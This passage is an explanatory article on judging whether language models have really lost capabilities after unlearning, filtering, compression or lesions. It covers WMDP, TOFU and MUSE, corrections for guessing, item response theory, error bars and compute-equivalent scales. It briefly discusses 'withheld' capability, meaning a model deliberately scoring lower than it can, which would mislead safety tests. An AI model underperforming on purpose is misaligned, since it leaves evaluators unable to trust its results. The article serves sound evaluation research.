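# Inferring Lost Capability in AI Models from Behavioural Evaluations

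## What does it mean to say that a model has lost a capability?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It picks up knowledge and skills by training on very large amounts of text, and it can also lose them. Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge deliberately, such as knowledge about weapons or private individuals. A model can also get worse because someone compressed it to fit cheaper hardware, deleted part of it, or ran it on faulty software. In all these cases, the usual evidence of loss is behavioural. People ask the model the same questions before and after the change and compare the scores. Researchers disagree about how much this comparison can establish.

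One experiment shows the difficulty. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an openly available model. Unlearning methods alter a trained model to make it behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. The model's score on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge in the same format, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

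A fall like this could have at least four causes. The knowledge may be *removed*, meaning that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer hold it, as if the model had never been taught it. It may be *suppressed*, meaning that the weights still hold it but it no longer appears in the answers. The capability may be *degraded* because the model or the system running it was damaged. Or it may be *withheld*, meaning that the model can use the knowledge but does not, because someone trained or instructed it to score lower.

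Zephyr's steady MMLU score is evidence against general damage. Li and colleagues also tried two older methods for comparison, and both damaged the model broadly. SCRUB lowered the biology score to 43.8%, but it also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43. LLMU lowered the MT-Bench score to 1.00, while the biology score was still 59.5%. When a model is this damaged, a lower biology score is little evidence that it has lost biology knowledge in particular.

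Different people have different reasons to care which of the four is true. A company that serves a model through an interface keeps the weights private, so its users see only the output. If suppression holds against every way of asking that users can find, it is about as useful to the company as removal. If the company lets customers train the model further, it can repeat the unlearning before serving the result, as Li and colleagues point out. Withheld knowledge is worse for such a company, because the right cue brings it back and a safety test the model passed in the meantime was misleading. Degradation is usually a fault to repair, and the repair may bring back the hazardous knowledge along with everything else.

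Someone who releases the weights has no such control. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further, inspect it or edit it, and the release cannot be taken back. Suppressing or withholding knowledge at best delays access to it, whereas removed knowledge has to be taught again from suitable data. Li and colleagues say that their unlearning method does not deal with relearning in open models.

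### Capability and performance

A model's capability is what it can do under favourable conditions, while its performance is what it does on one test. Reports of benchmark results often treat the two as the same. Kearns (2025) criticises this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the psychological concept of construct validity, which a test has if it measures what it is meant to measure. He gives several reasons to doubt that benchmarks do this. A model may have seen the test questions in training and score well from memory. The answer key may contain errors. Several studies found that paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can shift scores drastically even though the model has not changed.

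The inference from score to capability can therefore be put in one line:

score = f(capability, test items, way of asking, disposition to answer)

A fall in the score can come from any of the four. Li and colleagues used the same questions and prompt before and after unlearning, which rules out a change in the test's difficulty. The way of asking could still matter, because unlearning may have changed how the model responds to that kind of prompt while leaving the knowledge accessible in other ways. They counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal in words could not by itself lower the score, though a disposition to rate the wrong letter highest could.

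When a model's test score falls, we can try to draw three conclusions, each harder to establish than the last. The first is that the model's capability fell, and not just its score. The second is how much capability was lost, which is harder to judge because percentage points on a test are not units of knowledge. The third is whether the capability is gone or hidden, which is hardest because a removed capability and a suppressed one can produce the same answers. From Zephyr's biology score, a careful reader would accept that something happened to the model's use of its biology knowledge, but would hesitate to say how much was lost or whether it is gone or hidden.

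### Weights, activations and log-probabilities

A modern language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far, transforms the list using its weights, and passes the result on. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the prompt. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

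The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. These products become tiny for long answers, so researchers usually work with their natural logarithm, called the log-probability and measured in nats. The example answer has a log-probability of −1.02 nats. An answer with a log-probability one nat lower is about 2.7 times less probable.

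The log-probability of the correct answer contains information that a count of right answers omits. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a question a probability of 0.60, or −0.51 nats. After some intervention, that probability falls to 0.24, and a wrong option now has 0.30. The question counts as wrong, though the log-probability of the correct option has fallen by only 0.92 nats. If the probability had fallen to 0.001, the question would also count as wrong, but the log-probability would have fallen by 6.4 nats.

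### How capabilities get lost

Most unlearning methods start with a forget set, which is text the model is meant to lose, and a retain set, which is text it is meant to keep. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training on the forget set, changing the weights to make the correct text less probable instead of more probable. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that it soon ruins the whole model, which ends up producing gibberish.

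*Gradient difference* minimises −L(forget) + L(retain), where L is the usual training loss. The first term makes the model worse on the forget set, and the second trains it on the retain set to limit wider damage.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the aim of gradient ascent and puts a brake on it. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

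(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives to the text, p₀ the probability the original model gave it, and β a positive constant. As p falls far below p₀ the fraction approaches zero and the push fades, so examples already dealt with stop driving the model away from where it began. As β goes to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

*Representation misdirection* (RMU), which Li and colleagues used on Zephyr, acts on the model's activations rather than its answers. At one chosen layer, it pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, so that later layers can extract little from them. A second loss term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. The method changes the weights of only three layers, and its inventors concluded from this that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than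 unlearns it".

In *filtering of training data*, developers remove unwanted documents before training begins, so the model learns their content only to the extent that the filter misses some of them or other texts teach the same thing. Someone with the documents can still add the knowledge later by further training.

*Compression* reduces the memory or computation a model needs, either by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or by deleting weights that seem to matter little (pruning). Any loss of capability is a side effect, and nobody chooses which capabilities are affected. A *lesion* is damage that an experimenter causes deliberately to see what changes, for example by setting chosen weights to zero. Because the experimenter knows exactly what was damaged, lesions can be used to check whether scores track the damage.

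### Three benchmarks and what they score

The biology questions above come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which contains 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A model's score is the share it answers correctly. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. To check whether these questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Zephyr's accuracy on them was close to its accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning, so the drop was not limited to the published questions. Zephyr also became much less accurate on MMLU's ordinary virology and computer security questions, which unlearning was meant to leave intact. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score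 likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. This infers capability from performance, and their own remark about obfuscation is a reason to be wary of the inference.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of not knowing where a model learned something by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first teach a model all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. *TOFU* evaluates both the wording of the model's answers and the probability of the true answer, adjusted for length. A model may start giving wrong answers while the true one remains as probable as before. The main measure is the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, each adjusted for length. The ratio is below 1 when the paraphrase is more probable than the false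 answers are on average.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and sets six criteria, three of which concern forgetting. Verbatim memory measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original when it is given the opening of a passage from the forget set. Knowledge memory measures how closely the model's answers to questions about the passages match the correct ones. Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell, from the probability the model assigns to the text, that the forget set was ever in the training data. The other three criteria concern general usefulness, large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. *MUSE* tested eight methods. Most reduced both kinds of memory to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage.

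### The never-taught reference

A low score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score if the capability had been removed, and that score need not be zero. Before Llama-2-7B was trained on TOFU's invented authors, its answers scored 0.36 for overlap with the true answers, presumably because answers to such questions are worded similarly. After training, they scored 0.98. A model that had truly lost this knowledge should score about 0.36 again. A much lower score would mean that the unlearning had done more than remove the knowledge.

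Researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with a never-taught reference, which is a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the standard definition. Training involves chance, so training without the forget set can produce a range of models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same models with the same probabilities, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance. The distance can be measured on the models' weights or on their behaviour. This definition became standard because its target depends on a fact about training, whereas someone would have to choose a cut-off score.

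TOFU applies the definition with a statistical test. It compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the reference model, and calls the resulting p-value forget quality. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. This is weaker than showing that they are the same, especially for the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions. Even on that set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes markedly depending on whether the test uses the original answers or paraphrases of them.

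MUSE's leakage score compares the model with the reference, and is zero when text from the forget set stands out from unseen text exactly as much for both. A deviation in either direction counts as a failure, because either the forget set remains too probable and the method did too little, or it has become abnormally improbable, which reveals the deletion. On the news articles, *GROM* (2026) finds values above 100 for both NPO and gradient difference, which on MUSE's definition is a sign that the methods went too far.

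WMDP has no such reference, because nobody trained a Zephyr without the hazardous biology. We can compare the 31.2% only with the 25% expected from guessing. A model that was never taught this material but knows general biology might well beat 25% by ruling out bad options.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues argue that the field uses the term "unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve it for work that names a precise forget set and aims to match a model retrained without it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, methods that overwrite one fact with another as editing, and training a model to say "I don't know" as refusal. In their view, WMDP measures suppression of a capability. Even a TOFU result isn't evidence of unlearning in their sense when a later paper drops the benchmark's reference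 model and only counts failures to answer. They also object that MUSE treats lower memory scores as better without comparing them with the reference model's scores.

Yoon and colleagues' best argument concerns skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use, and the model gets better at mathematics. Asked to undo this, the developer makes the model fail on those particular problems. A test on the same problems would suggest that the skill is gone, even though the model is still better at every other problem. The example is hypothetical, but Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording, brief further training or even quantisation brought back supposedly forgotten material. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the older scoring method, which treats lower accuracy on WMDP as better forgetting.

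The contrary view is that not answering is enough. In many deployments the danger is that a model will reveal private data or unsafe instructions, and a model that reliably fails to produce them has done what its operator wanted. Yoon and colleagues concede this where the aim is only to control outputs. They also accept keeping "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each has its own standard of evidence. Their concession seems right for a company that keeps its weights private and tests many ways of asking, but it does not help someone who publishes the weights.

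Another objection is that the reference model, retrained without the documents to be forgotten, may still reproduce the facts in them because other documents in the remaining data contain those facts. Yoon and colleagues reply that this is not a failure when the request is to delete particular documents, since the model learned the facts from material it was allowed to use. But it is clearly a failure when the aim is to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, because a model could match the reference exactly and still answer the hazardous questions.

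## How much lost capability does a given drop in score represent?

A model that knows nothing would still score about 25% on a test of four-option questions by guessing, so only the part of a score above 25% is evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model scores 65% on such a test, and 30% after someone alters its weights. The part above 25% shrank from 40 points to 5, so the model kept (30 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 12.5% of its knowledge. Dividing 30 by 65 would give 46%, which is too high because it counts points the model could get by guessing.

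The correction follows from a simple picture of how a model answers. It knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, succeeding at the chance rate g. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to

k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

With g = 0.25, the model in the example went from knowing 53% of the answers to knowing 6.7%. Zephyr's score on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, so it kept 49% of its raw score but only 16% of its score corrected for guessing.

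The chance rate depends on the number of options. The reasoning tests that Kearns analyses have between 2 and 19 options per question. A score of 55% means k = 10% on a two-option test and about 52% on a 19-option test, so an average of raw scores across such tests is hard to interpret.

The correction assumes that a model either has the knowledge to answer a question or picks at random from all the options. Damage may instead leave partial knowledge. If a model could once answer 53% of the questions from knowledge and has lost all of those answers, but can still rule out one wrong option on each of those questions, it would score about 29%. A model that keeps full knowledge of one answer in 15 and guesses the rest would score 30%, almost the same, although the two have lost different things. A model can also score below chance if something biases it towards particular wrong options. This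 makes k negative, which is meaningless as a share of knowledge.

If a reference model that was never taught the capability is available, its score should replace the chance rate in the formula. If the reference model scores 30%, the model in the first example has kept none of the capability.

### Ability and difficulty

The correction for guessing also treats all questions alike, although an easy question tells us little about a strong model and a hard one tells us little about a weak model. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, takes this into account. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that someone answers a particular question (an "item") correctly:

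P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises as θ passes b. The graph of probability against ability is an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends.

The flat ends matter when we try to measure a loss. Imagine a test whose items all have a = 1, half of them easy (b = −1) and half hard (b = +1). The formula gives these expected scores:

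| Ability θ | Easy items | Hard items | Whole test | Points lost if θ falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 93% | 9 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 15 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 19 |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | 31% | 15 |
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 16% | 9 |

When a model loses one unit of ability, its score falls by about 19 points if it started at θ = 1, about 9 points if it started at θ = 3, and less than one point if it started at θ = 6.

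Comparisons between benchmarks can therefore mislead. Suppose a lesion lowers a model's biology score from 93% to 84% and its history score from 69% to 50%. If both tests are built like the one in the table, the model lost the same amount of ability in each subject. Its history score fell about twice as far because biology started nearer the ceiling. A floor can also hide a loss. A model that already scores close to chance on chemistry can't lose many more points there, so an intervention that wipes out its remaining chemistry ability will look harmless.

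For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter c raises the floor of the curve to the chance rate:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Kearns turns this formula round to convert a score s on a whole test into an ability:

θ = b + (1/a) · ln((s − c)/(1 − s))

If we assume for simplicity that all the questions in a test are equally difficult, and set a = 1 and c = 0.25, Zephyr's biology ability fell by about 2.5 units, and its ability on MMLU, where it lost one point, fell by about 0.05 units. On this scale the biology loss is about 45 times the general loss, compared with about 32 times in raw points. The size of a unit depends on a. With a = 2, both losses would be half as large, and nobody has estimated a for these questions from models like Zephyr. The logarithm is also undefined when a score is at or below the chance rate, so a score of 25% shows only that the ability is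 far down the scale.

### Sampling error

Scores also vary by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of a score s on n questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n), which is the typical size of its chance variation. For a model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, this is 1.45 percentage points. If we test this model on 1,000 questions, alter it, and test it on another 1,000, the two scores will typically differ by about 2 points even if the alteration had no effect.

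Most before-and-after comparisons use the same questions both times, which removes much of this noise, because a question that was hard for the original model is usually hard for the altered one too. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test for such comparisons that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the altered model gets 30 wrong that the original got right, and gets 10 right that the original got wrong. The score has fallen by 2 points, which would mean little if the models had answered separate sets of questions. But if the alteration had done no harm, each of the 40 changed answers would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse, and a split at least as lopsided against the altered model as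 30 to 10 would come up only about once in 900 tries.

Kübler and colleagues estimate that in typical comparisons of compressed models, ignoring the pairing makes the error look about 2.2 times too large. In one case, they compressed some of the numbers that Llama-3.1 8B Instruct holds in memory while running, and its accuracy over several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points. Someone who treated the two scores as independent could have attributed the drop to chance. By their paired test, a result this lopsided would have had a probability of about 1 in 59,000 if compression had not made the model worse.

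The evidence of damage is the imbalance between new errors and new successes. Some researchers have proposed counting all changed answers, but that count is not a good measure of damage by itself. Kübler and colleagues point out that answers also change when nobody has degraded the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the software and even which other requests the machine is handling at the same moment.

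They also advise dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change, because these cost money to run and add nothing to the test. They could remove almost half of the MMLU-Pro benchmark this way and keep most of the questions that mattered. This is good advice for detecting a loss, but it shows how little the size of a drop in percentage points means. The drop in the example above would be 50 points instead of 2 if we kept only the 40 questions whose answers changed, even though the models and the loss are the same.

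In reading tests such as DROP, many questions concern the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage gets several of them wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP was about three times the naive one. According to a survey of this work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. An apparent loss can therefore be noise even when it exceeds the published error bars.

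Scoring a model by the probability it assigns to the right answer, rather than by one sampled answer, reduces the noise. In one of Miller's examples, where questions of every difficulty are equally common, this cuts the variance of the score by two-thirds. Always taking the model's most probable answer can distort the score. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. Sampled answers would be right 67% of the time on average, but the most probable answers would score 75%. If a tester samples answers in one test and takes the most probable answers in the other, the score changes even if the model hasn't.

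A large drop is easy to establish, but it is harder to estimate how much capability is left. Zephyr's fall of 32.5 points is far outside sampling error, but on a test of 1,000 questions, its score of 31.2% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Within two standard errors of that score, Zephyr could have kept anywhere from about 9% to 24% of its knowledge and lost anywhere from 2.0 to 3.1 units of ability. Converting scores into either measure magnifies errors near the floor, where unlearned models tend to end up.

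Claiming that an intervention left a capability intact requires a different test. A small evaluation will often miss a real loss, so a non-significant drop is weak evidence that nothing was lost. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which require first deciding how large a change would matter. For example, someone who considers losses under one point harmless would have to show that the data rule out anything larger.

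### Whether the questions still measure the same thing

All these conversions assume that a question has the same difficulty and discrimination for a damaged model as for an intact one. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains that two groups' scores can be validly compared only if the test measures the same thing in both. The paper is about giving language models personality tests written for people, but the same problem arises when comparing a damaged model with an intact one.

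The test in the table shows how the assumption can fail. A model at θ = 1 should get 88% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, or 69% overall. Suppose damage lowers its overall score to 50%. If the items still work as before, its ability is now 0, and it should get 73% of the easy items and 27% of the hard ones. But if it gets 50% of each, its ability would be −1 based on the easy items and +1 based on the hard ones, so the overall estimate of 0 doesn't match its performance on either set.

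Damage could easily produce such a pattern. In intact models, a question's difficulty partly depends on how often the fact appears in training text, so a lesion that hits the weights for some common facts will make easy questions hard. Damage can also impair an ability that every question requires, such as matching an answer to its letter. All the questions then become harder, and the result looks like lost knowledge of biology. A model told to score lower may also show an unusual pattern of difficulty.

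This assumption is hard to test. The usual method looks for *differential item functioning*, where two groups of equal ability perform differently on the same item. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a problem with using this method to compare versions of a benchmark in different languages. The groups must be matched on ability, but the language itself affects how well the models do overall, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. For damaged models the problem is circular, because we would have to know how much ability each model had lost before we could match it with an intact one. The method also needs many models in each group, and someone investigating a fault usually has only one damaged model.

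Evaluators can still compare the pattern of errors with the expected one. If the easy and hard items imply roughly the same ability, the estimate is more believable. If they imply different abilities, as in the example, reporting the two scores separately would be better than converting them into one number.

### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

So far we have treated each test as measuring a separate ability. If performance on many tests depends on a few broader abilities, we could combine the scores to say what kind of capability a model had lost. Kearns tried this with the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which cover tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap. He compared three ways of estimating abilities from scores.

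The first is a *latent-factor model*, which psychologists use to study intelligence. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. Kearns used five hidden abilities, and one of them accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Earlier researchers found a similar dominant factor and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better on nearly everything.

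The second comes from research on *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. It summarises the scores with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. It does not allow for errors specific to one test. The first combination, or component, again accounted for most of the variation, at least 73% every time Kearns ran the analysis.

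His own *structured capabilities model* first converts the scores with the S-shaped curve described above. It then explicitly includes the influence of model size on the hidden abilities, and it keeps the error terms. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tasks with several steps.

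Kearns's results suggest that the dominant factor broke up mainly because he converted the scores, though he gives much of the credit to including model size. When he converted the scores and left size out, the three largest factors came to 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. If the conversion was the main cause, part of the apparent general ability came from analysing raw percentages as if each point meant the same amount everywhere on the scale. Including size did improve the two criteria he used to balance fit against complexity, but the versions without size fitted the data slightly better in absolute terms.

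He also tested how well each method predicts results on a new task. He left out one set of questions at a time and predicted the scores of the best 20% of models from those of the rest. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for the scaling-law method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). His test treats the two sets of errors as independent, but the difference is still not significant when they are paired by task (p ≈ 0.18). One of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of the difference.

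The main limitation for inferring lost capability is that Kearns compared ordinary models, none of which had known damage. Counting and sarcasm may improve together as models grow but depend on different weights, so a lesion could destroy one and spare the other. The factors describe how capabilities tend to develop during training. Only experiments that deliberately damage models can show whether capabilities are also lost together.

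### Loss as missing training compute

Because performance depends strongly on the resources used in training, some researchers express lost capability in those resources. They estimate how much training computation an ordinary model would need to perform only as well as the damaged one. They start with the damaged model's *loss* on a body of text, which is the average negative log-probability, in nats, that it assigns to the correct next token. A lower loss means better prediction.

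Equal changes in loss are not equal changes in capability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that bringing the loss down from 10 to 9, when a model is barely better than random, takes much less training than bringing it down from 3 to 2. They therefore convert it in two steps. First they train ordinary models of several sizes, measure the loss L of each on the text in question, and fit the curve

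L = α · C^(−β)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and α and β are constants. Then they take the loss of the altered model and find the point on the curve where an ordinary model has the same loss. If the altered model's loss is r times that of the ordinary model it started from, the equivalent computation is r^(−1/β) times the original amount.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent β. If β is 0.05, a 10% higher loss corresponds to about 85% less computation than the original (1.1^(−20) ≈ 0.15). If β is 0.1, it corresponds to about 61% less. A small error in the fitted curve can therefore change the result a lot. β also differs between kinds of text, so the researchers need a separate curve for each subject.

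Shilov and colleagues used this scale to assess a method called *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). It sorts a capability into a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. In each layer they set aside a small group of weights, belonging to one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. The training text falls into three groups:

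- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- The remaining text, including any unwanted text that the labels missed, trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They hope that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject will also mostly change the reserved weights, because the model already uses those weights for that subject.

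In their main experiment they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. For comparison they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. They fitted the curves to four ordinary models with between 34 million and 254 million weights. The table gives the share of training computation that each altered model had in effect lost on each kind of text:

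| Text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models trained for as long as the others and used the time saved to train on additional general text. Elsewhere, the paper reports that SGTM carries a 6% penalty on general knowledge.

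The weakly filtered model comes close to a never-taught reference for biology, but its figure is 95% rather than 100% because it could still pick up some biology from other articles, and general skill with English helps it predict biological text. A model can therefore lose everything it was taught about a subject without reaching 100% on this scale. Near the top of the scale, small differences in percentage also correspond to large differences in the computation that remains. A loss of 95% leaves one twentieth of the computation and a loss of 99% leaves one hundredth, so the weak filter leaves five times as much as SGTM.

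The figure for SGTM is also less certain than the others. The training settings in the paper imply that the smallest of the four ordinary models used about 1.8% as much computation as the largest. SGTM's figure of 1% is lower than that, so Shilov and colleagues had to extend their curve below the smallest model they had trained. The figures for the two filters fall within the measured range. Other researchers often add a constant to the formula to account for the part of any text that no model could predict, and a curve with such a constant could give a different answer outside that range.

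Shilov and colleagues also used missing training data as a unit. They trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and used SGTM to remove the Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so it retained less than 1% of what it could have learned from the unlabelled text. This comparison isolates the effect of the Spanish text because both models saw the same English, whereas a model trained with less computation overall is worse at English too.

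*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured the effect of filtering with the same kind of scale on larger models. Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and misses unwanted sentences in harmless documents, so Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, aiming to remove medicine and keep the rest of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in educational web text. With *loss masking*, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

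They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. To find the equivalent computation, they fitted a line to the results of models trained on unfiltered data, with both computation and loss on logarithmic scales. For the largest models, removing tokens was equivalent to dividing the training computation by more than 7,000, and filtering documents was equivalent to dividing it by about 30. As percentages like those above, these are losses of 99.99% and 97%. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

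The compute scale can separate losses that a benchmark can't. On two sets of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the largest models scored near chance regardless of the filtering method, so their scores barely reflected the large difference between the methods. But on open-ended health questions, token filtering made answers much less correct than document filtering did.

The figure of 7,000 may depend on the same kind of extrapolation as the 99% for SGTM. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so their smallest model used roughly 1/870 of the computation of their largest. If the unfiltered models covered the same range, the equivalent point lies well below the smallest of them. The conclusion that token removal did far more than document filtering is therefore safer than the exact factor.

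Neither paper shows that loss on text measures dangerous capability. Shilov and colleagues say that their models were too small for tests such as WMDP to be very informative, and that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks. Rathi and Radford point out that measuring loss favours loss masking, which acts directly on the prediction of medical tokens, so they added the exam and health questions. Outsiders also usually can't construct this scale for a commercial model, because it requires a family of ordinary models trained on the same kind of data.

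### Where the compute scale breaks down

The scale assumes that the altered model is no worse than some ordinary model at an earlier stage of training or a smaller size. On a four-option question, an untrained model divides probability roughly equally among the four letters, so the correct one gets about 25%, a loss of 1.4 nats. A damaged model may give the correct letter only 0.1% of the probability on those four letters, a loss of 6.9 nats. Even a model with no training does better than this, so no ordinary model is a match. The formula will still return a very small amount of computation, because its predicted loss keeps rising as computation approaches zero, but that amount doesn't correspond to any model.

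A small share of tokens can cause a large rise in average loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats per token on biological text, and an intervention raises the loss to 30 nats on one token in 20 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises to 4.35 nats. With β = 0.05, that is equivalent to dividing the training computation by about 1,700, even though the model predicts 95% of the tokens as well as before. Such a high loss on the affected tokens may mean that the intervention suppressed the model's knowledge rather than removed it, and measurements inside the model can help to determine which happened.

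Shilov and colleagues saw this danger in their own method, since deleting weights can leave some tokens with probabilities worse than random. Before measuring the loss in their main experiments, they added an adjustable correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and trained only these corrections, on both the wanted and the unwanted text. They did the same for the filtered models. They also examined the distribution of losses on individual tokens and found that SGTM had raised the loss on biology broadly, so the higher average was not due to a few extreme values.

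These checks make the SGTM result more credible, but the correction can only change a given token's probability by the same factor in every context. It can restore the word "enzyme" if the model has become less likely to produce it in all contexts, but not if this has happened only where "enzyme" is the right answer.

Rathi and Radford's comparison of filtering with RMU, the method used on Zephyr, shows that a model can have a higher loss after a shallower change. Their RMU models started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so the compute scale would rank them as having lost more capability. But they needed less further training on medical text than the filtered models to return to the level of an unfiltered model.

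## When part of a model is deliberately damaged, do its scores show how much?

The conversions described so far estimate lost capability from a score, but researchers usually can't check the estimate against the true loss. Lesion experiments allow a partial check, because the researcher chooses the damage. Two lesions that remove the same number of weights can still do different amounts of harm. But if scores are a guide to damage, larger lesions should generally lower them further, and a model with a large part missing should score lower than an intact one.

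### What neuropsychologists infer from damage

Neuropsychologists have long drawn similar inferences about the brain, using injuries they did not choose. Much of their evidence comes from aphasia, a loss of language abilities that often follows a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar but understand speech fairly well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

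A *dissociation* occurs when brain damage impairs one of a patient's abilities and spares another. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or the impaired one may be more demanding, so that any damage would affect it first. A *double dissociation* adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. If one patient can name objects but not repeat sentences, and another can repeat sentences but not name objects, a difference in difficulty does not explain both cases. The traditional conclusion is that the brain handles the two abilities in separate modules.

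Crossed deficits do not always mean that a network has separate modules. In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged small artificial networks that they had built to model a reading disorder. According to *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026), graded damage produced crossed deficits even though the networks had no separate modules.

Suppose naming depends 70% on component X and 30% on component Y, while repetition depends 30% on X and 70% on Y. Deleting half of X removes 35% of the support for naming but only 15% of the support for repetition. Deleting half of Y does the reverse. If both tests are so easy that a 15% loss doesn't lower scores, the result looks like a perfect double dissociation, even though both tasks use both components. Crossed deficits therefore show that two tasks depend unequally on different parts, but not that each task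 has its own part.

### Similar totals from different lesions

Roll and colleagues applied the methods of aphasia research to language models. Each layer of these models consists mainly of an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. Attention uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw on, and the value and output matrices determine what information to pass along. The feed-forward part uses three more, called gate, up and down.

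For each lesion, the researchers picked one of these seven matrices in one layer and set each of its weights to zero with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They did this in five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

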